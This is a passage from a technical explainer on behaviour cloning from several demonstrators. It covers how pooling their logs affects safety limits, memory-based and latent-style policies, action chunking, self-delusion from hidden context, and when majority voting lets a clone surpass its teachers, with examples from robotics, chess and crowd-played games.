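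Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it does not. The two readings are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which is within the limit. This policy also has the highest expected reward. In half of its runs, the rover therefore enters a tunnel whose expected cost, given the sensor reading, is above the limit, even though a clear tunnel is available. Requiring a deterministic policy does not solve this, because always taking tunnel A is already deterministic.

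Ho and colleagues instead require the limit to hold again after every observation, counting the cost so far and the expected remaining cost. The rover then takes tunnel B whenever the sensor indicates rocks. For a trajectory-level mixture, the equivalent rule would require each person in the mixture to keep the limit individually, which would exclude the person whose cost is 5 units.

They credit Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) with an earlier version of the objection. Normally, an optimal policy remains optimal from any later point in the run. When the limits apply to the expected number of visits, the only optimal policy may lack this property. Limits that apply to each run avoid this problem.

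Even if every demonstrator keeps a limit on the average cost of their worst 10% of runs, the mixture can break it. Suppose the limit is 1. One demonstrator's runs all have a cost of exactly 1. The other's have a cost of 2 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the worst 10% also average 1. If each supplies half of the pooled runs, the worst 10% of the pool consists of 2.5% with a cost of 2 and 7.5% with a cost of 1, which average 1.25. A clone whose state includes the cost so far has the same distribution of total costs, so it breaks the limit too.

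### Inferring the limits from several people

Safety limits are often unwritten. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method for inferring them from people who have different goals but respect the same limits, such as drivers on different routes. CoCoRL describes each person by the expected discounted totals of certain features, such as time spent too close to other cars. It treats a policy as safe if its totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals.

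If every cost is a weighted sum of these features, any such policy keeps every average limit that all the demonstrators kept. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. When the clone's training discounts later records in the same way, the visit-weighted average is in this set, by the occupancy theorem. The fixed-weight average may be outside it.

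Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) object in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that CoCoRL only lets a learner replay what the experts did, so it may do very badly on a new task. This is fair if the features count every state and action separately. With a few broad features, a new route can have the same feature totals as the old ones. In Lindner and colleagues' driving example, a car trained on people's left and right turns learns to go straight. But the safety guarantee fails if the real cost depends on something the broad features leave out.

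Kim and colleagues assume that the rewards are known and infer the safety limit from well-rewarded behaviour that the experts avoided. With a single task, this method can forbid everything the expert did not do. Demonstrations of several tasks help narrow down the limit, since a person who clears the table and one who makes toast go to different parts of the kitchen but both avoid breaking plates. Their proof that the limit can be identified exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, a condition they call strong.

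Both methods define safety by expected cost, so neither would necessarily detect the problem on the two-stage route. One person averages 1 shortcut at stage 1 and 0 at stage 2, and the other averages 0 and 1. The clone averages one half at each stage, exactly halfway between the two people, so CoCoRL would accept it. CoCoRL would reject the clone if a feature counted second shortcuts within a run, because both people have zero of these while the clone averages 0.25.

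The demonstrators may have different limits. If one driver never uses the left lane and another never uses the right, the pooled log shows both lanes in use, so neither looks forbidden. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Qiao and colleagues for such cases, which infers who produced each run and then learns separate limits for each person. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also groups unlabelled runs, but assumes that everyone shares the same hard limits and differs only in preferences.

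### Which limits survive pooling?

The table covers limits that every demonstrator keeps individually.

| Limit | Fixed-weight average or mean action | Visit-weighted average | Visit-weighted average with the cost so far in the state | Trajectory-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | can break it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Forbidden states or actions | can break it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
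| Total cost of every run | can break it | can break it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Chance of exceeding a total | can break it | can break it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Average of the worst few per cent of runs | can break it | can break it | can break it | can break it |

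## How can one policy keep to one demonstrator at a time?

A program with a separate policy for each person can produce the trajectory-level mixture directly, but pooled logs often omit the demonstrators' names. A single policy can produce the same mixture without names if its actions depend on what has happened so far in the run.

### Weighting people by the run so far

Both state-wise averages weight the demonstrators by how likely each of them is to be the one acting. The fixed-weight average uses only the shares $w_i$, while the visit-weighted average also takes the current state into account. A policy with memory can use the whole run up to now, $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that person $i$ produced this history is

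$$w_i(h_t) = \frac{w_i \prod_{u<t} \pi_i(a_u \mid s_u)}{\sum_j w_j \prod_{u<t} \pi_j(a_u \mid s_u)}.$$

The environment's own probabilities cancel because they are the same for everyone. The memory rule mixes the demonstrators' actions with these weights:

$$\pi_{\text{mem}}(a \mid h_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_t)\, \pi_i(a \mid s_t).$$

This reproduces the trajectory-level mixture exactly. To prove it, write $W_t$ for the denominator of the first formula, so that $W_0 = 1$. Substituting the weights into the second formula gives

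$$\pi_{\text{mem}}(a_t \mid h_t) = \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}.$$

When we multiply these ratios over all $T$ steps, everything cancels except $W_T$. A complete run therefore has probability

$$P(\tau \mid \pi_{\text{mem}}) = E(\tau)\, W_T = E(\tau) \sum_i w_i \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_i(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which is its probability under the mixture.

Each run has the same probability under this policy as under the mixture of demonstrators, so everything that depends on whole runs also matches, including the worst runs and the chance of exceeding a budget. On the two-stage route, taking the first shortcut puts all the weight on the person who then takes the safe road. In the three-cell corridor, the first step shows which walker to follow. The match also holds from new starting states, but the visit-weighted average was slower than both people when every run began in cell 2.

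The proof holds even if the next state depends on the whole recorded history and not just the current state, as with the two drugs that are safe only separately. But the next state must not also depend on who is acting.

A model can learn the memory rule from unlabelled logs. The ratio $W_{t+1}/W_t$ is simply how often action $a_t$ follows history $h_t$ in the pooled data, so a model trained to predict the next action from the full history arrives at it, given unlimited data. The memory can also be compact. After each action, the weights change by

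$$w_i(h_{t+1}) = w_i(h_t)\, \frac{\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{mem}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

so one number per demonstrator is enough.

### Two people who usually disagree

Suppose two people repeatedly choose between left and right. One chooses left with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each supplies half of the runs. Across all runs, the first action is left half of the time.

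If the first action is left, the memory rule's weight on the first person rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the next action is left with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. By symmetry, the first two actions agree in 82% of runs. The mixture gives the same rate, because each person's first two choices match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$. Under state-wise mixing, the two actions are independent, so they agree in 50% of runs.

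The difference grows with the length of the run. The first ten actions all agree in 35% of runs under both the mixture and the memory rule, but in 0.2% of runs under state-wise mixing.

Under the memory rule, the odds never have to settle on one demonstrator. Each left action multiplies the odds that the policy is following the first demonstrator by nine, and each right action divides them by nine, so after one of each the odds are even again. The runs still have exactly the same distribution as if one demonstrator had been chosen at random at the start of each run.

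### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists knew this result before it appeared in the theory of sequential decisions. A player can choose a complete plan at random before the game (a mixed strategy) or randomise separately at each decision (a behaviour strategy). Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in any finite game, each kind of strategy can reproduce the outcome probabilities of the other, provided the player remembers their own earlier moves and what they knew when they made them, a condition called perfect recall. Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in 1964.

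The trajectory-level mixture corresponds to a mixed strategy, and the memory rule corresponds to the matching behaviour strategy. The theorem does not apply to a memoryless policy because such a policy lacks perfect recall. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, it has no record of which direction it was moving.

The theorem also holds in the other direction. In the example of two doctors who disagree on ten yes-or-no decisions, the state-wise average is equivalent to drawing one of 1,024 complete plans before seeing each patient.

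### Telling the model who is acting

If the logs contain the demonstrators' names, the simplest method is to give the model the name as an extra input. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) did this for a robot that folds T-shirts. One operator's demonstrations lasted 59 seconds on average, while another's lasted 205 seconds and produced worse folds. A single model folded like whichever operator was named in the prompt. When the prompt contained no name, the model averaged over the operators, because its training had included examples without a name.

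A programmer can draw an operator's name at random before each run, which gives the trajectory-level mixture, or always use the best operator's name. The usual alternative is to train only on that operator's demonstrations, which discards everyone else's data.

A label can also describe a style instead of a person. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning*, point out that most of a run may say little about its style. Drivers who overtake on the left and on the right may drive identically until they overtake. The method therefore gives more weight to records that are typical of a style. If $z$ is the style, the weight of a record is

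$$\frac{p(z \mid s, a)}{p(z)}.$$

In the paper's tests, which included Atari games and data from professional basketball players, this method recovered the different styles better than ordinary cloning with labels.

However, the weighting exaggerates the differences between styles. For each style, the best policy under the basic weighted objective is proportional to $p(a \mid s, z)^2 / p(a \mid s)$ rather than to $p(a \mid s, z)$. For the person who goes left 90% of the time, this gives a policy that goes left 98.8% of the time. Such exaggeration may be useful in a computer game, but it is a drawback if the aim is to reproduce existing behaviour.

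### Models with memory

Without demonstrators' names, the model has to infer from the run which demonstrator to follow. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared cloning with and without memory on Robomimic, the set of robot-arm tasks on which Pan and colleagues later tested regression. The model with memory was a recurrent network, which processes a run step by step and carries forward a summary of the earlier steps.

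For most tasks, one experienced operator supplied 200 demonstrations. The mixed data came from six operators of varying skill, who each gave 50 demonstrations. In the Transport task, which needs two robot arms, people worked in pairs. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task and input | Proficient, no memory | Proficient, memory | Mixed, no memory | Mixed, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
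| Can, exact positions | 95.3 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| Square, exact positions | 78.7 | 84.0 | 52.7 | 78.0 |
| Square, camera images | 62.0 | 82.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Transport, exact positions | 17.3 | 71.3 | 11.3 | 65.3 |
| Transport, camera images | 55.3 | 72.0 | 18.7 | 42.0 |

On Square with exact positions, memory added 5 points with one operator and 25 with six, as we would expect if memory helped the model keep to one person. The other rows are less clear. With camera images, memory added 20 points on Square even with a single operator, and on Transport with exact positions it added 54 points with either kind of data. So memory must also help in ways unrelated to telling people apart. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest one reason is that people don't act purely on what they currently see, so even one person's actions can depend on earlier ones.

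Under the conditions of the occupancy theorem, the visit-weighted average and the trajectory-level mixture have the same expected return, so memory should not raise the success rate. The gains must therefore come from violations of those conditions, such as limited data or missing information, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

The two kinds of data differ in more than the number of people. The mixed set is larger, but some of its operators are less skilled, and its Square demonstrations average 269 steps, compared with 151 in the other set. The researchers also tested each model repeatedly during training and reported its best result, which a user without a simulator could not do.

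They then divided the six operators into three pairs by skill. These are the success rates on Square with exact positions:

| Operators | Demonstrations | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay pair | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 |

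Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's lowered the memoryless clone's success from 58.7% to 46.7%, still well above the 22.0% it reached on the worse pair's demonstrations alone. With memory, the same addition raised success from 66.0% to 73.3%. Every pooled clone did at least as well as one of the two clones trained on its pairs separately. But each pooled set is twice as large as either of the sets it combines, which could hide a loss from pooling. Guo and colleagues compared sets of equal size and found such a loss.

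We can hold the amount of data constant by comparing the worse-and-better set with the 200 demonstrations from the single experienced operator. The difference is 32 points without memory (46.7% against 78.7%) and 11 points with it (73.3% against 84.0%). The experienced operator was probably more skilled than the average member of the two pairs, so this comparison still mixes the effects of skill and pooling.

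Real models also have limited memory. Suppose two doctors treat patients identically except that one starts with drug A and the other with drug B, and each drug needs its own follow-up on day 30. If the model sees only the last ten days, it no longer has a record of which drug the patient started on and may give the wrong follow-up.

### A hidden style variable

Another option is for the model to learn its own labels. During training, an encoder network summarises the demonstrated actions in a few numbers $z$, the latent style, and a decoder network learns to predict the actions from the state and $z$. After training, the decoder alone is the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, and a program supplies $z$.

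The program has to keep the same $z$ for the whole run. If $z$ identifies the demonstrator, drawing it once per run gives the trajectory-level mixture. Redrawing it at every step makes the policy switch between demonstrators mid-run, which gives a state-wise average.

Training can also produce a $z$ that carries no information about the actions. The program has to draw $z$ without seeing the actions, so training usually penalises the encoder when its output differs from the prior, a fixed or state-dependent distribution. This penalty, weighted by $\beta$, limits how much $z$ can reveal about the actions.

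Datres and colleagues prove that a strong penalty erases the style. To distinguish $K$ equally likely alternatives perfectly, $z$ has to carry $\ln K$ nats of information on average, which is 0.69 for two. (A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits.) But a model can always ignore $z$ and pay no penalty. If its loss is then $L_0$, the best model's total loss cannot be higher, so

$$\beta \times \text{information in } z \;\le\; L_0.$$

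The information in $z$ is therefore at most $L_0/\beta$. In the navigation tasks, $z$ almost identified the demonstrated route when $\beta$ was small. As $\beta$ increased, the information fell sharply and the success rate fell towards zero.

The penalty is probably too strong in Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used robot-learning method introduced in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023). ACT's default penalty weight is 10. *The Latent That Never Was* (Kang, 2026) reports that trained ACT models have a prediction error of about 0.09 on one of the original tasks. By the inequality above, $z$ can then carry at most about 0.009 nats of information, roughly a seventy-fifth of what it needs to distinguish two styles.

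Yet the 2023 paper had reported that the latent style was crucial. It compared ACT trained with and without the encoder on two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg. Removing the encoder made almost no difference with demonstrations from a scripted program, but with human demonstrations it reduced the success rate from 35.3% to 2%. The paper attributes this to variation in the human demonstrations, which the scripted ones lacked.

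One person supplied all the human data, so this result is not evidence about several demonstrators. It also no longer looks like good evidence for the latent style, because Kang repeated the comparison with the original code and never found the large drop. In ten pairs of training runs with the original images, success was 3.3 percentage points higher with the encoder than without it, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to +13.6. Kang could not establish what caused the published drop.

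Even a working encoder could not have made ACT follow one demonstrator for a whole run. The encoder computes a separate $z$ for each short sequence of actions, and after training ACT always sets $z$ to zero, so it has only one style.

Kang also added a known style to the data. A coin toss decided whether a scripted robot handed over the cube high or low, and the camera images did not initially show which. With penalty weights of 0.001 and above, $z$ barely helped the decoder. Without the penalty, $z$ identified the choice perfectly and reduced the prediction error early in the run by 72%. But setting $z$ to zero, as ACT does in use, raised that error 3.6-fold because the decoder had come to depend on $z$. The penalty prevents this dependence, but in these tests it also removed the style.

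A latent variable can be informative without describing a person's style. In the human cube data, removing the penalty made $z$ a good predictor of the speed of the next few movements, but $z$ still did not reliably predict the speed, smoothness or path length of the whole demonstration.

### Committing to several actions at once

ACT's other main idea is to predict a whole sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before predicting again. The policy can therefore switch from imitating one demonstrator to imitating another only between chunks.

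Suppose two people pass through the same states but disagree at each of 100 steps. For each chunk of actions, a policy independently picks one person to follow, with probability equal to that person's share of the data. If the shares are equal and each chunk lasts 25 steps, the policy follows the same person for all four chunks with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$.

| Steps per chunk | Chunks per run | Runs with one person, equal shares | Runs with one person, shares of 90% and 10% |
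|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | practically none | 0.003% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 25 | 4 | 12.5% | 66% |
| 50 | 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A policy completely avoids switching between demonstrators only if it commits to a chunk of actions as long as the whole run, but then it cannot react to anything that happens on the way. Shorter chunks are enough if the demonstrators soon reach different states. At the fork, for example, once the policy is on one branch, that branch shows which demonstrator to follow.

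In the ACT experiments, lengthening the chunks from 1 step to 100 raised the average success rate from 1% to 44%. Chunks of 200 and 400 steps did slightly worse. These averages cover two tasks, with scripted and human data. Since half of the data came from a program and the rest from one person, the gain can't come from separating demonstrators. The paper attributes it to fewer opportunities for errors to build up and better handling of behaviour that depends on the past, such as pauses.

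Predicting actions in chunks does not prevent averaging either. ACT minimises the absolute error, so it tends towards the median of each action in the chunk, and Kang notes that these medians can form a sequence that nobody demonstrated. Suppose three people each take two of three shortcuts, and each skips a different one. Two of the three people take each shortcut, so the median policy takes all three and exceeds the limit of two that each person kept to.

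ACT can also predict a new chunk at every step and average the overlapping predictions for the current action, which makes the motion smoother. But if one chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, their average may go straight into the obstacle.

### When the demonstrators knew more than the learner

The memory rule uses the policy's own past actions as evidence about which demonstrator it is following. This is harmless if the demonstrators differ only in their habits, because the environment responds the same way to all of them. It can cause serious errors if the demonstrators acted on information that the learner lacks.

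*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes an earlier model of such cases, in which a hidden context stays fixed for the whole run. The demonstrator's identity is also fixed for the run, but it affects only the actions, whereas the hidden context can also affect the outcome.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's runs learns that whichever box someone opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with 100% probability, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

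Suppose half of the patients in a hospital have an infection that doctors recognise at the bedside but do not record. The doctors give these patients an antibiotic every day and never give it to the others. A clone with memory gives each patient the antibiotic on the first day with probability one half, then repeats that choice, because every patient in the log got the antibiotic either every day or never. Unless later measurements change the clone's choice, a quarter of all patients will have the infection and never get the antibiotic. A memoryless clone would treat each infected patient on about half of the days.

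Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Their paper shows three runs of 20 rounds in which the model treated its own plays as evidence. In two of them, it settled mostly on a wrong machine.

Playing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other given machine, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Getting no payout multiplies those odds by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. A play with no payout therefore doubles the odds in favour of that machine.

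The remedy is to learn only from the consequences of one's own actions, not from the actions themselves. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The notation $do(a)$ means that the learner chose the action without knowing $\theta$. The second formula therefore leaves out the term $P(a \mid \theta)$. With this formula, the learner was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three printed runs.

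But if people differ only in their habits, the remedy cancels the effect of the memory rule. The outcome term is then the same for everyone, so the weights stay at $w_i$ and the policy becomes the fixed-weight average. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* runs into the same problem. It treats the unknown demonstrator as a source of bias, because that person's earlier actions help determine the current state, and proposes removing the bias by reweighting the records with a learned model of the environment. The target is the probability of each action if someone placed the run in state $s$ regardless of who was acting. This is again the fixed-weight average, which is the slowest of the pooled policies in the three-cell corridor.

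The remedy can be slow even with better-informed demonstrators. In the Lighthouse corridor, if the student does not treat its own steps as evidence of where the goal is, the goal remains equally likely to be at either end until the student sees one of them. It therefore chooses each step by coin toss, like the memoryless imitator. If it does treat its steps as evidence, it walks straight to one end, and half of the time the goal is at the other. The best student would then turn back, but the log contains no run in which a teacher had to do so.

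A log may not show whether people acted differently out of habit or because of what they knew. Suppose half of the people open box 1, half open box 2, and everyone finds a prize. Both boxes might always contain prizes, or only one might in each run, with everyone knowing which. Copying either group works every time in the first case and half of the time in the second, but the logs are identical. More runs of the same kind would not help, so Ortega and colleagues say that the problem is not a shortage of data.

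Memory can mislead a model even with a single demonstrator. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a car whose recorded images include the brake light on the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a hazard, the light turns on, and the driver usually keeps braking in the next moment. A model can therefore learn to brake whenever the light is on, even without a hazard.

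Delusions matter less when observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Otherwise, the learner needs more than recorded runs. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) finds that a learner with access to the history can handle a hidden context if it practises and compares its own runs with the expert's. Training only on the expert's runs works under much more restrictive conditions. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act while an expert who knows the hidden fact states what they would have done at each step, so that the learner sees the right action after its own mistakes. In a hospital, doctors would have to review the clone's decisions using the bedside information missing from the chart.

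## When does combining demonstrators state by state beat all of them?

Under the conditions of the occupancy theorem, a clone that samples its actions cannot have a higher expected return than the best demonstrator. To beat every demonstrator, a state-wise policy has to take some actions more often or less often than they appear in the log.

Even the fixed-weight average sometimes beats every demonstrator. In the example with cells A and B, each person freezes in one of the two cells and averages 6.85 steps under the 100-step limit. A policy that draws one of the two people at every step leaves either cell with probability one half per step, so it averages 2 steps there and 2 steps overall. Random draws interrupt bad habits such as freezing, but they interrupt good habits too, which is why the same rule was slower than both people in the corridor.

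### Taking the most common action

The simplest such rule is to take whichever action is most common in the pooled log for the current state. In the three-cell corridor, this means stepping towards the nearer exit from either end cell. In cell 2 the two directions tie, and either will do. The policy then needs 1 step from each end cell and 2 from the middle:

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 1}{3} = \frac43 \approx 1.33.$$

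Each walker averages 2 steps, and no policy can do better than 1.33. Giving each walker one vote would not reach 1.33, because every vote would be a tie. Counting records instead of walkers breaks the tie in the end cells.

The usual argument for voting is that it cancels individual errors. Suppose five people do a task with 20 steps, each with a right and a wrong action. At each step, each person has a 20% chance of having the wrong habit, independently of the other people and the other steps. One person gets everything right with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. The majority is wrong at a given step only if at least three people share the wrong habit:

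$$10\,(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5\,(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 5.8\%.$$

The voting policy therefore gets all 20 steps right about 30% of the time.

Choosing the most common action in each state can remove random mistakes, even with one demonstrator. If someone takes the right action on 80% of visits to a state, a policy that always takes their most common action there is always right in that state. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms everyone it learned from.

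### Chess models stronger than their teachers

Zhang and colleagues looked for the effect in chess. They trained models, called ChessFormer, to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Each model's input was the list of moves so far, without the board position.

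A setting called temperature controls how a model picks its move. At temperature 1, it samples moves with the probabilities it has learned, as the pooled clone does. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. The researchers rated the models at several temperatures through games against the chess engine Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths.

At temperature 0.001, the models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures. The third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them at all.

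To see where the gain came from, the researchers compared the weakest model's low-temperature moves with moves sampled at temperature 1 in the same positions, using 100 of its games. Stockfish estimated that the lower temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, from 37.8% to just under 40%. The gain was small in most positions and above 5 points in some. This fits the idea that weak players lose games through occasional blunders, and that different players blunder in different positions.

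Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the third model's failure: a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in the 1500 data were indeed less varied than those in the other two sets. The explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three models and few comparable positions from the middle of the game.

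The ratings are also somewhat indirect, because the researchers placed Stockfish on the Lichess scale through games against other bots, not against the people in the data. ChessFormer reads the whole game so far, so it is not a purely state-wise vote and can give more weight to players who would have made those moves, as the memory rule does.

The opponents in that calibration were versions of Maia, a family of models built to predict human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, describe nine models, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. A Maia model plays the move it predicts a human in its band is most likely to make, without looking ahead. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that every version plays above its band.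 They compare the 1100 version to a committee of players rated 1100 whose individual mistakes average out.

The public ratings only partly agree. Lichess has rated the 1100 version at 1520 in bullet, a very fast form of chess, but the 1900 version at only 1751 in rapid, a slower form. These ratings are snapshots, the site rates each form of chess separately, and the bots use prepared openings, according to the project page *maia chess*. Still, like the ChessFormer results, the ratings suggest that voting improves play more for weak players than for strong ones.

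Maia-3, a newer version presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), takes both players' ratings as input, so it can imitate a chosen skill level instead of pooling different levels. Its design is unrelated to ChessFormer, despite the similar name. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves in a standard test, compared with 55.9% for the previous best model.

### Errors that people share

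A vote cannot remove a mistake that most people make. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of extra votes. If any two voters' errors have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.3$, eight votes count as 2.6, and no number of votes ever counts as more than $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

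In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied independent and shared errors separately. They created artificial experts who wrote about a fictional world, and trained a language model on the texts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers, it did about as well as a single expert.

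Pooling can still work when people share misconceptions, as long as those who know a subject write about it more often. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own specialities.

With specialists, a clone can beat everyone even if it samples its actions. Suppose a heart doctor and a lung doctor each see 90% patients from their own speciality and 10% from the other's. Each makes the right decision for 90% of patients in their own speciality and 50% in the other. If the hospital's patients are half heart and half lung cases, either doctor alone would be right 70% of the time. A clone of the pooled records copies the heart doctor for 90% of heart patients, and likewise for lungs, so it is right with probability

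$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 86\%.$$

The occupancy theorem still holds here. Each doctor is also right 86% of the time on their own caseload. The clone matches that average, and it beats both doctors only when each of them has to treat every patient.

Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition for this kind of gain. Let $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$ be the expected rewards of two experts on case $x$, and let $g_a(x)$ and $g_b(x)$ be their shares of the records of that case. A sampling clone can beat both only if

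$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0.$$

In other words, the expert who is better on a case must tend to supply more of the records for that case. For the two doctors, the value is $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. The condition is not sufficient, because if one expert is better at everything, combining them with a colleague only makes the result worse than using that expert alone.

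A program can also learn which person to rely on in which state. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained ten small chess models, each on one grandmaster's games, and combined the five strongest. In each position, a router network gives most weight to two of the five. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win, the combined model scored 15.0 percentage points higher than the model they had all started from, while the best single-grandmaster model scored 11.5 points higher. The combined model also beat a single model trained on all the grandmasters' games, and a version with the same router whose five models were trained on random selections of games.

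So knowing who played each game helped. But the combination beat imitations of grandmasters, which are far weaker than the grandmasters themselves. Some of the gain may also come from fewer illegal moves, since one illegal move loses the game and the single-player models got through only about 78% to 87% of their games without one.

### One plan or several?

In the next example, taking the most common action does worse than anything a demonstrator did. Two guards close up a building with two doors. One starts at the front door, walks to the back door to check it, returns and leaves. The other starts at the back door and does the same with the doors swapped. Each takes 3 steps.

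If the log records only which door a guard is standing at, it has the following entries for one run by each guard.

| Door | Walk to the other door | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 2 | 1 |
| Back | 2 | 1 |

A clone that samples from these records leaves with probability 1/3 at every step, so it also takes 3 steps on average. A policy that always takes the most common action walks back and forth forever.

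A single demonstrator can cause the same failure. In the dosing example, most recorded decisions are to continue, so a policy that takes the most common action never stops the drug. In cells A and B, where most records show someone staying put, such a policy always stays put and averages 11.8 steps under the limit, worse than either person.

Voting helps when people follow the same plan and make independent errors, because the less common actions are then mostly mistakes. It hurts when people follow different plans, or when different stages of one plan look the same in the log, because the less common action may then be the step that completes the plan. In the guards' case, recording whether the guard has already checked the other door fixes the problem.

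Voting works in chess even though, as Monroe and colleagues point out, chess players have plans too. One likely reason is that the position contains nearly everything that matters for the rest of the game, so a strong move is usually strong whatever the player was planning a few moves earlier.

The log can help distinguish independent slips from actions that belong to a different plan. If the less common actions belong to a different plan, one of them makes others more likely later in the run, whereas an independent slip predicts little about the rest of the run. This test can mislead when skill varies, because a weak player makes more mistakes throughout.

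### Crowds at one controller

Live crowds have used both sampling and voting to choose actions. In February 2014, *Twitch Plays Pokémon* let viewers of a video stream play *Pokémon Red* together by typing commands such as "up" into a chat. More than a million people took part, and they finished the game after 16 days. In anarchy mode, the game carried out commands one after another as they arrived, which resembles a state-wise average that gives more weight to people who type more. In democracy mode, it counted the commands over a short period and carried out the most popular one.

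Suppose the character has to walk 20 steps along a ledge, and 5% of the commands would make it fall off. If the game carries out commands as they arrive, the character gets across in about 36% of attempts ($0.95^{20}$). With a vote at every step, it always gets across. But voting would not settle a dispute between two equally large groups who want to go to different towns, since a different group could win each vote.

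We cannot tell from the 16 days which mode was better. Viewers saw the video with a delay, so they often responded to a situation that had already passed. Some people sabotaged the game. Viewers also chose the mode, and they switched to democracy for difficult passages.

Researchers have built more controlled systems. *Real-time crowd control of existing interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) presents Legion, which lets several online workers operate an ordinary computer program together. The paper evaluates different ways of combining the workers' input across several applications. *Using Real-time Feedback to Improve* explains that the workers all watch the same video of the program, and Legion merges their input into a single stream of commands. In Lessel, Vielhauer and Krüger's *CrowdChess*, viewers play chess together against a computer and choose among six ways to combine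 their suggestions. Delay matters less in chess because the position does not change while people vote.

### Following whoever does best from here

Voting treats a common action as a good one. A program that knows how well each demonstrator would do from each state can choose by results instead. Let $V_i(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ onwards if person $i$ acts until the end of the run, and let

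$$V_{\max}(s) = \max_i V_i(s).$$

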